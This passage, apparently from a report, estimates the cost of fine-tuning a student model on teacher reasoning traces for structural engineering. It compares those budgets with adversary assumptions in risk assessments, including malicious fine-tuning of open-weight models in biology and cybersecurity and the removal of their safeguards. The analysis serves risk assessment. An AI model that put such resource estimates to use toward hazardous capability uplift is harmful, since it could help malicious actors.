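| **Full cost** | **$11,000 ($2,070–$142,000)** | **$14,300 ($2,640–$171,000)** | **$55,100 ($10,300–$511,000)** | **$399,000 ($71,200–$3.53 million)** |

The ranges are very wide because the low column assumes everything goes well and the high column assumes everything goes badly. Few real projects would be near either end.

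Technical staff are the largest cost up to 10,000 traces, and experts checking questions are the largest above that. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 10,000 traces adds only 30% to the full cost because both sizes need the same pipeline and test, so a team that has built those has little reason to stop at 1,000.

A single training run on 10,000 traces costs $135 in the central case, and the full cost is more than 100 times as high. At a million traces, one run costs $13,500 and the full cost is about 30 times as high. Several well-known projects publicised only the cost of a single run.

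### When a public dataset already covers the field

If someone has published suitable questions and traces, the project pays nothing for prompts, traces or filtering. The technical staff also need only half the time in this estimate, because they have no pipeline to build. The expert still has to check a separate test, since questions from the public dataset would mostly measure how much of its training data the student has memorized.

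| Cost line | 1,000 traces | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | $68 ($7–$1,470) | $675 ($68–$14,700) | $6,750 ($675–$147,000) | $67,500 ($6,750–$1.47 million) |
| Evaluation | $150 ($10–$750) | $150 ($10–$750) | $150 ($10–$750) | $150 ($10–$750) |
| Technical staff | $4,000 ($1,000–$24,000) | $4,000 ($1,000–$24,000) | $8,000 ($2,000–$48,000) | $16,000 ($4,000–$96,000) |
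| Experts on the test | $2,500 ($0–$90,000) | $2,500 ($0–$90,000) | $2,500 ($0–$90,000) | $2,500 ($0–$90,000) |
| **Total without labour** | **$220 ($16–$2,220)** | **$825 ($77–$15,500)** | **$6,900 ($685–$148,000)** | **$67,700 ($6,760–$1.47 million)** |
| **Full cost** | **$6,720 ($1,020–$116,000)** | **$7,330 ($1,080–$129,000)** | **$17,400 ($2,690–$286,000)** | **$86,200 ($10,800–$1.66 million)** |

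Technical staff are the largest cost up to 100,000 traces, though training runs cost nearly as much at that size. At a million traces, training accounts for 78% of the total, so this is the only central case where finding cheaper GPUs would matter most.

At 100,000 traces, using the public dataset saves about $37,700, including $26,000 for experts' time on questions and $3,000 for the traces. A public collection of reliable engineering questions would therefore provide most of the saving, even without traces.

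### When only a closed teacher will do

The central case uses Claude Opus 5.5 at its half-price batch rate. The low case uses GPT-6.2 Sol at half price, and the high case uses Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra at the standard rate. As in the earlier example with a summary, the teacher returns a fifth of the billed tokens, so filtering and training cost four fifths less than if it returned them all.

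| Cost line | 1,000 traces | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traces | $150 ($31–$1,600) | $1,500 ($313–$16,000) | $15,000 ($3,130–$160,000) | $150,000 ($31,300–$1.6 million) |
| Training runs | $14 ($1–$294) | $135 ($14–$2,940) | $1,350 ($135–$29,400) | $13,500 ($1,350–$294,000) |
| Prompts, filtering and evaluation | $155 ($10–$771) | $203 ($15–$955) | $680 ($66–$2,800) | $5,450 ($570–$21,300) |
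| All labour | $10,800 ($2,050–$140,000) | $13,100 ($2,520–$154,000) | $44,500 ($9,210–$342,000) | $295,000 ($60,100–$1.84 million) |
| **Total without labour** | **$320 ($43–$2,660)** | **$1,840 ($341–$19,900)** | **$17,000 ($3,330–$192,000)** | **$169,000 ($33,200–$1.92 million)** |
| **Full cost** | **$11,100 ($2,100–$142,000)** | **$14,900 ($2,860–$174,000)** | **$61,600 ($12,500–$534,000)** | **$464,000 ($93,300–$3.76 million)** |

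At 100,000 traces, the closed teacher costs five times as much as the open-weight one, but the total budget is only 12% higher. Training is cheaper with the closed teacher, which offsets some of the difference, and labour is the largest cost in both budgets.

That comparison somewhat favors the closed teacher, because a summary may teach the student less than a full trace. The most expensive teachers also raise the budget substantially at larger sizes. With the central length and yield, a million traces from Fable 5.2 would cost $600,000 at the standard rate and raise the full cost to about $914,000.

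A large customer might pay less, because Anthropic negotiates volume discounts case by case. Anthropic also says that academic discounts may be available. The buyer would also need to check that the provider's terms allow training a model on its model's answers.

### Which assumptions matter most

The next table changes one input at a time for 100,000 traces and keeps the others at their central values.

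| Change | Full cost, open-weight teacher | Full cost, closed teacher |
|---|---|---|
| None | $55,100 | $61,600 |
| Yield falls from two thirds to one third | $58,200 | $76,600 |
| Traces and answers are twice as long | $65,100 | $78,100 |
| Ten training runs instead of five | $61,900 | $63,000 |
| Technical staff need twice the time | $71,100 | $77,600 |
| Experts spend ten minutes on each question instead of five | $81,100 | $87,600 |
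| Experts write every question, at an hour each | $342,000 | $348,000 |
| Every trace needs a new question | $453,000 | $460,000 |

With an open-weight teacher, the project could discard two thirds of its traces and pay only 6% more than in the central case, compared with 24% more for a closed teacher. A trial batch to measure the yield is therefore a better investment when the teacher is closed.

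The last two rows show how much the total cost depends on where the questions come from. The central budgets use each question for 16 traces, which worked in the OpenThoughts experiments at 31,600 traces. Nobody has shown that it works as well for structural engineering or at a million traces. If every trace needed a new question, and an expert spent five minutes checking each one, a million traces would take 83,000 hours of expert time and cost $4.2 million.

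If experts checked only one question in ten, the budget for questions at a million traces would fall from $260,000 to $26,000, but the dataset could contain more wrong answers. Although such errors did little harm in the mathematics experiments, they might do more here because the student model also has to learn facts, such as the limits in a design code.

### When nobody gets paid

A student or hobbyist might do all the work unpaid and so need far less money, but the work still takes time. The table uses the central case with an open-weight teacher and assumes one person with both technical and engineering knowledge working a 40-hour week. The tiers are the budget bands from Zhang used earlier.

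| Traces | Cost if unpaid | Tier | Cost if paid | Tier | Working time for one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $250 | under $1,000 | $11,000 | $1,000–$50,000 | 5 weeks |
| 10,000 | $1,190 | $1,000–$50,000 | $14,300 | $1,000–$50,000 | 7 weeks |
| 100,000 | $10,500 | $1,000–$50,000 | $55,100 | $50,000–$1 million | 22 weeks |
| 1,000,000 | $104,000 | $50,000–$1 million | $399,000 | $50,000–$1 million | 147 weeks |

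Zhang treats time and group size as separate attributes, and for these projects they matter more than the budget tier. The first three projects fall in the one-to-six-month band. The million-trace project would take one person almost three years, so in practice it needs a team, either paid or made up of volunteers with the right knowledge.

The scheme also lists buying a GPU cluster for fine-tuning as a typical expense in the $50,000 to $1 million tier. Zhang puts the price of one H100 at $40,000, so eight would cost $320,000. A single project doesn't need to buy them, because all five training runs on 100,000 traces take 2,250 GPU-hours, which cost $6,750 to rent.

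### What worst-case studies assume

Wallace and colleagues assumed a seven-figure budget when they tested gpt-oss in biology and cybersecurity. That budget covers only GPU-hours, so it should be compared with the training line rather than the full cost. At $3 an hour, $1 million buys about 333,000 GPU-hours. The five runs on a million traces use 22,500, about one fifteenth of that.

The gap comes partly from OpenAI's use of reinforcement learning and partly from a model almost four times the size of the student here. Wallace and colleagues also assumed an adversary with strong knowledge of machine learning, good software for reinforcement learning and the ability to collect data in the field, none of which the dollar figure includes. They note that building some of their own datasets probably took more expertise than a novice would have.

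OpenAI's final paper states these assumptions partly because METR (2025), an outside group that evaluates AI models, asked for them after reviewing an early draft of the methods. One of the six most urgent of METR's 17 recommendations was to say how much computing power, expertise and data the adversary would have.

Other published assumptions are smaller or less specific. Zhang collected descriptions of threat actors from the safety policies of twelve AI developers. Only one quoted passage, from the AI company Magic, includes a sum of money. It describes a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. A study by the research organisation RAND on protecting model weights from theft describes a skilled individual with a few weeks and up to $10,000.

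| Assumed actor | Money | Time | Largest dataset affordable in the central case |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's skilled individual | up to $10,000 | a few weeks | Money for almost 100,000 traces, time for perhaps 1,000 |
| Magic's undergraduate | $1 million for computing | three months | Money for over a million, time for between 10,000 and 100,000 |
| OpenAI's adversary | $1 million or more for GPUs | not part of the budget | Money for over a million |

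The last column assumes an open-weight teacher and unpaid work, and it applies only to the structural engineering project. RAND and Magic described different threats, but both actors with a deadline would run out of time before they ran out of money. A risk assessment that gives only a dollar budget therefore omits the constraint that would stop them first.

METR also points out that its review did not cover actors with more resources than OpenAI assumed. Its example is a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own purposes and then releases the weights. As with any re-released model, what later users could obtain would depend little on their own budgets.

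### Whether money, skill or test data is the limit

Money is rarely the limit for 1,000 or 10,000 traces. The central computing bill is under $2,000 with any of the three starting points, which many individuals can afford. The main barrier is knowing how to do the work and how to tell whether it worked.

The technical part of that barrier may be getting lower. Anthropic advertises Claude Fable 5.2 as well suited to machine learning research, and says it can run comparison experiments and improve a model's scores without much prompting. If an AI agent did three quarters of the technical staff's work, the full cost for 10,000 traces with an open-weight teacher would fall from $14,300 to about $8,300, plus the price of running the agent. A beginner with an agent could also get further without other help. Even so, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that many users lack the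 skill or the incentive to remove an open-weight model's safeguards, which is easier than teaching the model a new field. The report expresses more concern about highly motivated actors.

A strong model can write thousands of engineering questions for a few dollars, but an expert has to notice when a question leaves out the load or the answer key uses the wrong safety factor. An expert also has to check the test that the project uses to decide which student model to keep. In a specialised field, a shortage of good questions and tests is therefore more likely than a shortage of money to limit the project at every size in these budgets.

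The strongest objection is that a careless actor could skip the checks, use whatever questions a model wrote and train only once. With 10,000 traces and no testing, the central estimate for computing would be about $500. The resulting model might even be good, since student models often learn from imperfect data. But success would be uncertain, and the actor would have trouble finding out whether the training had worked.

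In hazardous fields, safeguards like those Anthropic applies to Fable 5.2 may make the same traces unavailable even with a larger budget, so the prices for structural engineering don't automatically apply there.

### What a higher test score leaves out

These budgets cover the cost of a benchmark gain, not the cost of causing real-world harm. The structural engineering student could pass an exam and still be unable to inspect a cracked beam, notice that a soil survey was wrong or get a building approved. Those tasks need equipment, practical experience and other people, which the cost formula leaves out.

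OpenAI found a similar gap in gpt-oss. The fine-tuned model answered written biology questions very well but still fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even with training data aimed at that weakness. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the model did not reach the "High" capability level in either field. OpenAI had used its own advanced training software, so the seven-figure budget did not guarantee reaching that level. That conclusion applies to a model from August 2025. Developers spending the same money now would start from a stronger open-weight model and would have to repeat the test.

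Testing what a model helps people do also costs much more than measuring its score. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) studied whether AI models helped non-specialists with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It had 527 participants write plans and 67 experts grade them, and it lists the reliance on experts as a significant cost. If each person spent one eight-hour day on the study at $50 an hour, labour alone would have cost about $238,000. That is more than twice the central computing bill for training on a million traces, even though the study measured only what people could write down.
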